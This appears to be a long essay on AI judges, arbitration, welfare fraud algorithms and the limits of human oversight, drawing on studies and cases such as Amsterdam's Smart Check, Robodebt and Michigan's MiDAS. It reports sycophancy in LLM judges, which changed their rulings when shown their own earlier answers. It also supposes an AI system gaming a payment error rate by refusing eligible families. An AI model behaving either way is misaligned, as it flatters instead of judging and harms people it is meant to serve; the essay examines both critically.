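*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which laypeople rated the fairness of legal proceedings before human and AI judges. Participants thought the human judges were fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when people could interpret its decision. The gap seemed to come more from a belief that human judges are more accurate and thorough than from doubts that the AI would let the parties speak or understand their point of view. Chen and colleagues conclude that in some circumstances people see a robot court as no less fair than a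 human one.

If that is right, much of the public's preference for human judges should disappear once people know a system is more accurate. That would remove a practical obstacle to AI judges but would not show that they are fair. The participants rated other people's cases, and someone about to lose her home may care about different things.

A follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), tested arrangements in which a human has the last word. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. Human review closed the fairness gap even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. It closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among black liberals.

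The result is worrying because a signature seems to reassure people almost as well as a real review does. Public approval is therefore poor evidence that human sign-off protects anyone. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

The reaction of black liberals may reflect a lower opinion of human judges, since people who expect bias from a human judge have less reason to find one reassuring. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, describes a 2024 American study in which people generally disliked the idea of AI judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities disliked it less than the majority did.

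### How easily a judge should change her mind

A fair hearing requires a judge who can change her mind. If the judge has already decided, Dana's evidence makes no difference. But a judge who always sides with the better speaker is also unfair, because the landlord can win by hiring a better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured where AI models fall between these extremes.

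Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, so the cases had no agreed right answer. Four AI models of differing skill acted as advocates and wrote a total of 1,200 arguments. The study tested 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model using different amounts of reasoning. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and chose a winner.

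Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the judge ignored the arguments. If two advocates met *n* times and won *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the contests, the judge's persuadability for that pair was |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / (2*n*). The score is 0 if the two advocates won equally often and 0.5 if the same one always won. A judge that let one advocate win 75 times out of 100 would score 0.25.

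All 20 judges were persuadable to some degree. Averaged over all the pairings, the more successful advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, the range was 63% to just over 90%. So with some of these judges, Dana's chances in a close case would depend heavily on who wrote her argument.

Part of this effect may be legitimate, since a good advocate finds legal points that a judge ought to consider. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against a copy of itself that had also seen the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but the difference was mostly small and was statistically significant in only one. Legal content seems to matter somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain all of the advantage.

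Human experts did not provide a firm standard either. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side, and chose the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs. This is also a problem for Volokh's test, which needs a panel whose verdict does not depend heavily on who sits on it. Retired judges might agree more often, but this would need to be tested.

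A judge can score low on persuadability without being independent, if it barely distinguishes strong arguments from weak ones. This was true of the least persuadable judge in the main experiment, GPT-5-nano, a small model run on its lowest reasoning setting. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties in some of the cases, it changed its ruling 58% of the time, compared with 11% for the steadiest judges. When given only an argument against its earlier answer, it changed that answer about four times out of five.

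A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a different weakness. On a high reasoning setting, it changed its answer in 11% of trials when it saw only the opposing argument, but in 55% when it also saw its own previous answer. Suttle and Lillis connect this to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, which matters less when two parties want opposite results. Both models date from 2025. Their successors may do better, but a court could not assume so without similar tests.

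The flawless system would not favour Dana's landlord for having the better lawyer. It would already take into account the best legal arguments on both sides, so her own lawyer might never change the ruling. The hearing need not be a sham, though, because she would still have some influence if a good reason from her would have led to a different ruling. She could also tell the system things that aren't in any file, such as whether she wants repairs, compensation or an early end to the lease.

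### Reasons and mercy

Dana may want reasons to understand why she lost. Volokh expects AI judges to explain their decisions more fully than human judges, who often rule on a motion in a single line. But he admits the explanation would justify the result without necessarily describing how the program reached it. He thinks human judges are similar, since people often reach a view first and find reasons for it afterwards.

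That comparison is fair, but it means the explanation is less useful for finding errors. If the faulty system favoured the landlord because landlords in past cases kept better records, it could still write a convincing opinion about ventilation, and Dana would spend her appeal arguing about that. The testing Volokh proposes is a better protection. An examiner can give a program the same case twice, changing only a party's race and erasing its memory of the first answer, which nobody can do with a human judge.

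The flawless system would give good reasons, and Dana could rely on them in planning what to do next. She might still object that the system did not mean them. Volokh accepts that an AI judge cannot be sincere, but thinks sincerity in judges matters mainly because it helps produce sound results.

He treats compassion the same way. If people want merciful rulings, they can ask the panel which rulings are the most merciful, and a program might win even if no machine can feel compassion. Huq argues that mercy is a favour an official may grant or refuse, so nobody has a right to it, and it can't support a right to a human who might grant it. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object more generally that human failings are a poor argument for automation, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations.

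Suppose Dana had stopped paying rent because of the mould, though she had no legal right to, and the landlord wanted to evict her. A kind judge might give her three months to pay. The flawless system could do the same, and more consistently than human judges, whose leniency varies widely, judging by the asylum figures. Since Dana mainly wants to keep her flat, she would lose little by not having a human judge.

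Criminal sentencing is a harder case because the court also expresses the community's blame or forgiveness. It is at least doubtful that a machine outside the community can express these on the community's behalf, however well it chooses the sentence. This may help explain Tasioulas's view that using a robot judge in sentencing would sacrifice something of value.

Huq grants that human judges can use their discretion to keep legal standards open to revision, because lawmakers cannot specify every purpose in advance. He adds that other institutions could also do this, so the need for revision doesn't give any particular litigant a right to a human judge.

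### Who answers for the ruling

People can identify a human judge by name, appeal against her rulings, complain about her and sometimes remove her, but her immunity from lawsuits limits her accountability. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant sued a Nevada state judge, claiming that she had relied wholly on AI to decide a matter in his case. He argued that a judge who hands over the entire decision is not performing a judicial act and so loses this immunity.

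In August 2026, federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the claim. She held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that immunity protects judges even when they act in error or maliciously. Under this decision, someone in Dana's position could not get damages from a judge who had let a chatbot decide whether she kept her home. The decision does not establish that the state judge used AI, or approve of doing so. As Volokh wrote in Reason, a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

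Higher courts can do more. In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricted teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and cited declarations by four people who appeared nowhere in the record, among other errors that Senator Charles Grassley (2025) listed in a letter to Wingate. Wingate's court later acknowledged that a law clerk had used generative AI, but called the errors clerical. News From The States reported that a lawyer at the appeal hearing conceded that the matter was serious but said that AI had not told the judge to grant the order.

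On 22 October 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cancelled a later injunction in the case and sent it to a different judge. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the appeal judges said that the lower court, or perhaps its "AI agent", had manipulated the law to suit a policy agenda, and that an observer might question the court's impartiality. The ruling therefore concerned bias and false statements as well as the use of AI, and is not a general ban on judges using it.

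The court's remedy depended on having another judge available. If one system decided every case in the country, an appeal court could not reassign a case to a judge with a different outlook. Volokh recognises the related danger that someone could secretly reprogram AI judges to favour one side in certain cases. He points out that people can also bribe or threaten human judges, but only one at a time.

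The flawless system would never give Dana a wrong ruling, so accountability would matter to her only as a check on the system's power. A human judge is one way to provide that check, but an appeal court that understood the system's reasoning, or a legislature that could replace the system, might also provide it.

### A judge who could be in the same position

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a different reason for having human judges in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgment, so that judge and defendant could in principle change places. A human who sentences a thief could one day be tried under the same law, but an AI judge could not, even if all its sentences were right.

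This objection applies fully to the flawless system, because that system cannot lose a home or go to prison. The objection is based on an idea of equality, that people who live under a set of rules should be the ones to apply them to each other.

In practice, though, the roles seldom reverse. A well-paid judge who owns a house will probably never face eviction, and an immigration judge who is a citizen will never need asylum in the same country. Living under the same law may still restrain judges a little and help them imagine the other person's position. The argument is most convincing for juries, whose members come from the population they judge, and for serious crimes. It would be a weak reason to make Dana wait a year for a ruling on her gutter, even if a human judge could in theory have the same problem with mould.

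### Arbitration by consent

Volokh suggested trying AI judges in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) now does this on a small scale, with an AI Arbitrator for construction disputes that is limited to claims of up to $25,000. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) and an article on Mondaq describe the procedure as follows.

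| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Nothing yet | Both parties consent, and choose a binding or an advisory award |
| Submissions | Describes the exhibits | The parties file their arguments and evidence, and can edit the descriptions |
| Appointment | Prepares a checklist of possible conflicts of interest | The parties confirm the checklist, and accept or reject a human arbitrator |
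| Summary | Summarises the claims and evidence | The parties check the summary and comment on it |
| Outline | Waits for approval | The arbitrator reviews the summary and comments, and settles the structure of the legal analysis |
| Draft | Analyses the law and writes a proposed award | Nothing |
| Award | Nothing further | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, and so makes the decision |

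According to Mondaq, the arbitrator is appointed after the parties have commented on the summary. On either account, the parties can correct the AI's summary of what they said, but they cannot respond to its draft reasoning. Their comments reach a human before the AI does any legal analysis, which is better than involving a human only to sign the result. But the AAA has not published firm guidance on how closely the arbitrator must review the draft. Its early tests suggest savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time, which would shrink if arbitrators redid the AI's work.

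ADR Chambers, a Canadian arbitration company, gives its AI a larger role. ADR Chambers (2026) announced in August that its aiADR service identifies the issues, makes findings of fact and law, and reaches a decision. A human arbitrator then checks that the reasoning is sound before the company releases the award. The parties pay a fixed fee and get a result in less than two months. In both services the system drafts and a person signs, but in aiADR the human seems to act more as a checker than as the decision-maker.

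Several of the objections to AI judges don't apply when the parties consent. Two builders who choose the AI Arbitrator have authorised it themselves and decided that speed matters more to them than a full human hearing. Either can refuse and use the AAA's ordinary procedure. A mistake may cost them money, but neither can complain that somebody else imposed the AI on them.

People can freely choose an AI arbitrator only if they have an acceptable alternative. Dana's landlord could put an AI arbitration clause in the lease, and she might sign because she needs the flat. Even if she chose freely, she might not know how to write for an AI. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) warns that parties who understand AI could gain an unfair advantage over those who don't, and calls the option to appeal to a human judge an important safeguard.

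Public bodies often offer no choice. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada plan to put unemployment appeals through an AI drafting tool. A claimant there cannot take her claim to another state agency. Under the EU's data protection rules, consent is suspect in such cases, because a person can hardly refuse freely when a public authority holds so much more power than she does. Good results for willing builders are therefore little evidence on whether a court may impose the same system on a tenant or a defendant.

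A housing tribunal could offer Dana an AI ruling on Friday or a human hearing in the spring. Her son is sleeping in a damp room, so she would probably take the AI ruling, and she would be right to. But if most tenants did the same, the tribunal might stop paying for human hearings, and later tenants could no longer choose one.

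## Welfare and fair shares: what claimants decide and what the system decides

A tenant who chooses an AI ruling on Friday over a human hearing in the spring is mainly deciding about her own case, but a welfare office has to divide limited money and staff time among many claimants. If it spends an hour checking one claim, it can't spend that hour on another. There are several reasonable measures of fairness, and an office that satisfies one will often violate another, so a system can't simply maximise fairness without asking people which measure to use.

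### Why the measures conflict

Suppose an office uses software to flag claims that may contain mistakes, and staff then investigate those claims. Four figures describe how the software treats a group of claimants:

- *p* is the share of the group's claims that really contain a mistake.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those faulty claims that the software catches.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of its flags that are right.
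- The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that it flags anyway.

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that links them:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Out of *N* claims, *pN* contain a mistake, and the software flags TPR × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* correct claims.

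Suppose that half of the claims from people with irregular wages contain a mistake, but only a fifth of those from people with steady wages do. In both groups, the software flags 80% of the claims with mistakes, and 70% of its flags are correct.

| Per 1,000 claims | Irregular wages | Steady wages |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a mistake | 500 | 200 |
| Faulty claims caught | 400 | 160 |
| Correct claims | 500 | 800 |
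| Correct claims flagged anyway | 171 | 69 |
| False positive rate | 34% | 9% |

If Dana has irregular wages and fills in her form correctly, she is four times as likely to face a needless investigation as a neighbour with a steady job. The office could lower the rate of needless investigations in her group to 9%, the same as for steady earners. But if it still wanted 70% of its flags to be right, it would catch only 20% of the faulty claims in her group, compared with 80% among steady earners. Alternatively, it could wrongly flag 34% of correct claims in both groups and still catch 80% of the faulty ones, but then only 37% of its flags on steady earners would be right.

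Each kind of equality has a justification. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) explains that equal error rates reflect the idea that people who behave alike should face similar chances of a bad decision, while equal predictive value means that a decision is equally informative to the office whoever receives it. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify that an algorithm is fair, so demanding more kinds of equality at once does not help. Approximate fairness is still possible, with some loss of accuracy.

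The conflict disappears if the groups have the same true rate, and an office has some influence over those rates. People with irregular wages may make more mistakes because the form asks for a fixed monthly income, which they don't have. A better form would lower *p* for them, which adjusting the software cannot do.

The conflict also disappears if the software is never wrong. It would then flag only faulty claims, so its false positive rate would be zero in both groups. But it would still investigate people with irregular wages two and a half times as often, and someone who thinks both groups should be investigated equally often would object.

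Accuracy helps even less when there is not enough for everyone. Suppose one safe flat is free. Dana is in the most danger, another family has waited three years, and a third would gain most because the flat is next to the hospital where their daughter has treatment. Danger, waiting time and benefit are all fair grounds for choosing, and even complete information about the three families would not settle which should take priority. The system could pick one, but it would be deciding what fairness requires, and the families could ask what gave it the authority. It could also survey people or predict their answers, but somebody would have to decide whose answers count.

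### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to make such a choice when it tried to build a fair fraud model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. The city's investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. They found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not on gender, nationality or age.

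Amsterdam gave journalists the code for its welfare fraud model and ran their tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version. Among applicants who did not need investigating, the model flagged 44% of those without Dutch nationality and 26% of those with it. But among the applicants it flagged, 40% of those with Dutch nationality and 33% of those without it did not need investigating. The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and to Dutch applicants by the second.

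These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. City staff had made those judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective. The "true" rate in Chouldechova's identity may therefore contain some of the bias that the office wants to measure.

Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. With the same data, an office that cared more about wasted staff time might have equalised the share of flags that were wrong in each group.

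To reduce the gap, the data scientists reweighted the past cases used in training so that problem cases involving non-Western applicants counted for less and those involving Western applicants counted for more. The gap almost vanished, but the difference in how often flags were wrong grew. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared worse after the change. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women.

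In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and the bias reversed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners. Accounts of the rest of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding real problems. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam reports fewer false positives and apparently better performance, but an inconclusive test for bias. Either way, the city could not show that the model didn't discriminate, and in November 2023 the alderman responsible stopped the project, which had cost roughly €535,000.

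The decision to stop was defensible, but it did not give applicants a fair process. Caseworkers took over again, and the city's analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

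### What claimants say when somebody asks

Amsterdam consulted the people it planned to check. From late 2021 the city presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council persuaded the developers to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022 it advised the city to abandon the whole project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that searching everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. The city went ahead with the pilot, and the council closed in 2024.

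Claimants could influence how the model worked but not whether the city used it. The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought there was too much emotion in the council for it ever to agree. But the council had raised the danger of discrimination well before the tests confirmed it, and its point about proportion did not depend on emotion. If 30 applications in 1,000 are fraudulent, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones. Members also wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, endless paperwork and its general distrust of claimants. A fairness measure that compares groups can't show whether an office is too suspicious of all of them.

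A council of 15 can't show what claimants in general think. For *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In their first study, 987 Americans, a fifth of whom claimed welfare, imagined that public servants took eight weeks to decide a claim, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more people. They marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

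On average, people accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. In a second study of 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom received the benefit Universal Credit, people accepted 5 points more. In both studies, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the AI, by about 6 points on the scale. Telling the British participants that they could appeal to a human made no significant difference. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as public servants, people slightly preferred the public servants.

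Participants also guessed how the other group would answer. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 in the British one, even though the British participants earned money for good guesses. Having claimed other benefits or knowing a claimant didn't noticeably improve their guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost exactly.

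In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants gave errors about the same weight, but claimants gave speed only half as much weight as non-claimants did. This suggests that the difference between the groups does not arise because claimants, who suffer from mistakes, fear them more. An office that bought a faster system out of sympathy for people waiting would be overestimating how much claimants value speed.

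The gaps are small, and they don't show that claimants reject AI. An earlier version of the article, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), dates the first two surveys to 2022, so opinions may have changed since. But the studies show a problem with letting a system learn fairness from the public. If it averaged the American answers, non-claimants would have four fifths of the influence over how the office treats claimants. The flawless system would guess claimants' wishes better than their neighbours can, but it would still need a rule for how much weight to give those wishes.

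People who are free to define fairness themselves also propose ideas that the standard measures omit. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 people created 47 criteria for judging an AI system, and only 15 simply applied an existing outcome measure. Twelve participants wrote criteria about procedure. One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as everyone else, although discrimination law seldom protects people by occupation.

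### A model whose weights people set

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes software that would use people's judgements in deciding who gets humanitarian aid first, now that budgets have shrunk. Participants work through 27 dilemmas about scarce aid in one of six languages. From their choices, a model estimates how much weight they give to each of seven ethical criteria. It keeps eight separate patterns of weights instead of one average, because an average of many cultures' views may be a rule that none of them holds.

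When the system ranks real households, a person sets the weights, can ask why a household received its rank, and can overrule the ranking. The system may queue households for human review but may never reject one. This division of labour is clearer than Sætra's division between values and policies, because the weights are numbers that anyone can read.

So far, Nowak has tested the model only on invented people. A program generated 5.6 million sessions from preferences hidden from the model, and the model recovered them well enough to pass all 16 checks Nowak had set in advance. This shows that the method can find a pattern of weights if there is one, but it can't show that real people's sense of fairness fits seven criteria. Nowak is also keeping the names of the criteria secret until August 2030, so that future participants don't learn how the study scores them. That is sensible for an experiment,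 but an aid agency couldn't do the same, because families in the queue would need to know the criteria to dispute them.

The ban on rejection protects people less than it seems to. If there is money for 100 households, the household in place 101 gets nothing, even though nobody has turned it down. Whoever sets the weights largely decides which household that is. Nowak's design gives that job to a human but does not require that the people in the queue choose that person.

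### Who has to prove what

A claimant's power to act depends heavily on who has to prove what. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019), the government compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. The tax records gave yearly totals, so the scheme spread each total evenly over the year. A woman might earn nothing for six months while properly claiming benefits, then earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the next six. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year and hidden it while she was on benefits.

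People who got these letters had to show that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old. The scheme affected hundreds of thousands of people. In 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

Michigan had already made a similar mistake. In 2013 the state automated its checks on unemployment benefits with a system called MiDAS. According to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), MiDAS also averaged people's income, treated any discrepancy, however small, as fraud, and gave claimants ten days to respond. In two years it accused more than 40,000 people, and the agency demanded about five times what it had paid them. When the state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, it found that 93% did not involve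 fraud.

Claimants in Michigan could get a human to look at their case only by appealing. But nobody could explain how the system had reached its finding, and the law professor Michele Gilman considered the human review meaningless as a result. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented some of the accused, pointed out that people on benefits are the least able to get legal help.

In both schemes, one faulty calculation produced thousands of similar errors, but each person saw only her own letter, so it looked to her like a private dispute about her own records. A lawyer or auditor who saw many letters together could recognise the pattern. Even a good individual right of appeal is therefore a slow way to find this kind of mistake. If the agencies had needed to prove each debt before demanding it, the averaging would have failed at once, because a yearly total can't prove what someone earned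 in a given fortnight.

### New Zealand's law

New Zealand's government says it has learned to automate safely. In May 2026, Parliament passed a law that lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to make any decision under the provisions it specifies. The minister argues that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them simple, and that automating those would cut delays and give case managers more time for people (New Zealand Government, 2026). Officials told a parliamentary committee that this was a "no-brainer", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026).

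Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, promises in *Modernising our processes* to automate only decisions that follow set criteria and need no discretion. It also promises to tell people when a decision was automated and to have a person carry out every review that a claimant asks for. If the ministry can't remove bias from a process, its standard requires substantial human involvement.

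Green Party (2026) takes the opposing view that the law permits automation of any benefit decision and that a computer can't tell whether the rules fit a person's situation. The Ministry of Social Development itself reports that the Privacy Commissioner's office welcomed the stronger safeguards but was also still concerned about the breadth of the power. The Otago Daily Times editorial *AI needs scrutiny* objected that officials had assumed the public's support.

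The Green Party also compares the law to Robodebt. The comparison is unfair in one way, because the Ministry of Social Development (2025) stated before the new law that it did not use automated decisions to detect fraud or impose sanctions, the uses that caused harm in the Australian and Michigan schemes. But it is fair in another way, because claimants can lose money under the new rules if they don't respond. In New Zealand, the system would remove Dana's son from her benefit when he turned 18 unless she confirmed that he was still dependent on her and in education. Until now, caregivers did not have to get in touch. The ministry expects this change to save about NZ$20.5 million over five years. Much of the saving may come from ending payments for young people who have left school, but some could come from ending payments to caregivers who missed a letter.

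Claimants get at least 20 working days' notice where practicable, much longer than Michigan's ten days. If they don't reply, the ministry suspends the benefit and usually cancels it after eight weeks.

In 2026 the ministry wrongly suspended some people's benefits even though they had replied to reviews required by a 2025 law. The Otago Daily Times reported that more people than expected had confirmed their circumstances on paper, and staff could not process the forms in time. The minister first told Parliament that no main benefits had been wrongly cut, but later said "possibly". The ministry apologised and repaid the money but could not say how many people it had affected. The Green Party blamed automation, arguing that the system sent out notices without enough staff to handle the replies. The only established cause is a backlog of paperwork, and an office without computers could have made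 the same mistake if it stopped payments before processing the replies.

### Choosing whom to check in Britain and the United States

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. The department says staff will make every decision about a selected claim, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. It also says its reviews have saved £1.7 billion, though this figure covers the whole review programme, not the new model.

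The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, replies that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-British claimants. According to its research, only 21% of reviews find a payment error. A good model might reduce the number of reviews that find none. But the department will keep some of the selection criteria secret so that fraudsters can't get round them. If the model picked Dana because of her irregular wages, she could answer every question about her claim without ever learning why she was picked. Secrecy may be necessary for a few criteria, but then someone independent has to examine them on claimants' behalf.

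American states have a financial reason to check food stamp claims more. A 2025 federal law will make most states with error rates of at least 6% in their food stamp spending pay part of the benefits' cost. The national error rate was 10.6% in the 2025 fiscal year. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* cites experts who say such errors are usually unintentional, because the rules are complicated and people's circumstances change.

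Several states have bought AI to bring the rate down. Blake (2026), in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports these figures:

| State | System | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | AI and fixed rules that check cases before approval | 17,500 reviews in three months; $150,000 in potential errors |
| Nevada | Risk scores for existing cases; about $1 million | $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months |
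| West Virginia | The same software as Nevada; nearly $900,000 | Due to be fully working in early 2027 |
| Florida | Machine learning; $4 million approved | Members of Congress have questioned the plan |

Michigan's reviews found less than $9 in potential errors per case, but the state has not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case. Nevada says its system has not led to any wrongful denials or delays. Officials in all three states that already have the technology say caseworkers still decide. Advocates told Axios they saw little evidence of safeguards (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

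The more serious problem is that the target, the payment error rate, counts overpayments and underpayments to people who receive food stamps but leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away. A state can therefore improve its rate by demanding more documents and rejecting anyone who can't produce them. A more capable AI system would make this worse if its only goal were a low rate, because it would be better at finding cases it could refuse without raising the rate. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the system would make no error by the measure it had been given. Congress chose what the rate counts, and the families it leaves out had little say in that choice.

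### Paying people who have not asked

De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The records that help an office catch overpayments can also help it pay people who don't know their rights or find the form too daunting. New Zealand already uses automated decisions to grant its Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs. Amsterdam has software that fetches claimants' earnings from official records, so they don't have to declare them on paper. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the paper declarations often caused mistakes and a lot of stress.

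A legislative mistake gives a rough idea of how much such payments matter. In 2025 New Zealand's Parliament accidentally included the Winter Energy Payment in its law on benefit reviews, and thousands of pensioners missed out on it in 2026, although they were no less entitled to it than before.

Automation can also get money to people faster. Dong and colleagues quote the Australian welfare agency's 2019–20 report, which said the agency had automated most claims and processed 1.3 million unemployment benefit claims in 55 days, when that many would normally have taken two and a half years. The same government had run Robodebt. People still had to apply, and the figure doesn't measure how often the agency's decisions were right.

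The best measured comparison comes from Togo, where the Novissi programme used mobile phone data to find the poorest people for cash payments. In a rural evaluation that Nowak cites, it reached 47% of those who qualified. The government's alternative, choosing whole areas, would have reached between 33% and 45%. A test based on detailed household information would have reached about 63%, but Togo had no register to base it on. The algorithm therefore helped some people whom the realistic alternatives would have missed, but it still missed more than half of those who qualified. Anyone without a phone would need another way to enter the programme.

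Automatic payment makes claimants passive, in that they no longer do anything to get the money. They lose little when the task is a chore like filling in a form. Claimants could also refuse the money if the benefits office made that easy, which would matter to those who don't want the state combining their records.

Automatic payments can harm claimants when the office pays too much. American food stamp recipients must repay overpayments even when the state made the mistake, usually through smaller monthly payments. If an automatic system misread Dana's wages and overpaid her for a year, she would owe the money even though she had made no mistake and taken no action. To clear the debt, she might have to find old payslips, as the Australians did. An office that pays people without asking them should therefore bear the cost of its own mistakes, unless the person knew that the money was not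 hers.

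## How officials and citizens lose the ability to decide

Governments that automate decisions about people usually promise that an official will make the final decision. Officials in Britain and several American states have promised this for benefit checks, and a human arbitrator must approve every award that the AI Arbitrator drafts. New Zealand's law, however, lets its ministry automate decisions without human approval. Human sign-off keeps officials in charge only if they can recognise a bad proposal and have the time and authority to reject it. An office may have such officials when it adopts the system but lose them over the following years.

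### Why approval becomes routine

Automation bias is people's tendency to check less carefully once a machine has given them an answer. Dana's caseworker might overlook a supplement Dana is owed because the system raised no alert. Or she might stop the rent money because the system proposed it, even though a payslip in the file shows that the system misread Dana's wages. Some other people ignore an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

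*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research on both habits. Complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on a system too much, while having to answer for their decisions makes them rely on it less.

Quotas can have the same effect on an official who has no bias at all. Suppose Dana's caseworker must decide 30 claims in a working day of 450 minutes. Approving a proposal takes her 10 minutes. Rejecting one takes 40, because she has to write a report for her supervisor. If she rejects *x* proposals, she meets her quota only if

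10(30 − *x*) + 40*x* ≤ 450

so *x* can be at most 5. If the system is wrong about eight claims that day and she spots all eight, she must still approve three of them or miss the quota.

Managers have reason to ask officials to report why they rejected an AI system's proposal, since an official may reject a sound one out of prejudice or bad temper. But requiring extra work only for rejections also discourages officials from correcting the system's mistakes, which is the purpose of having them sign off. Managers could also ask for reasons for a random sample of approvals, and give staff extra time for rejections.

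### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The 2021 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, required a human to make the final decision wherever the likely impact was high. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

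Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that most research suggests people can't do what the policies ask. London police who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Explanations don't reliably help, because they can make people trust wrong advice more. The task is also odd, because an agency buys a system that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to catch the system's mistakes.

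The other flaw is that oversight makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame for it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. But the chief himself said the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Chen and colleagues have since strengthened this part of Green's case with experiments on "human-washing", in which even a cursory human review reassured the public.

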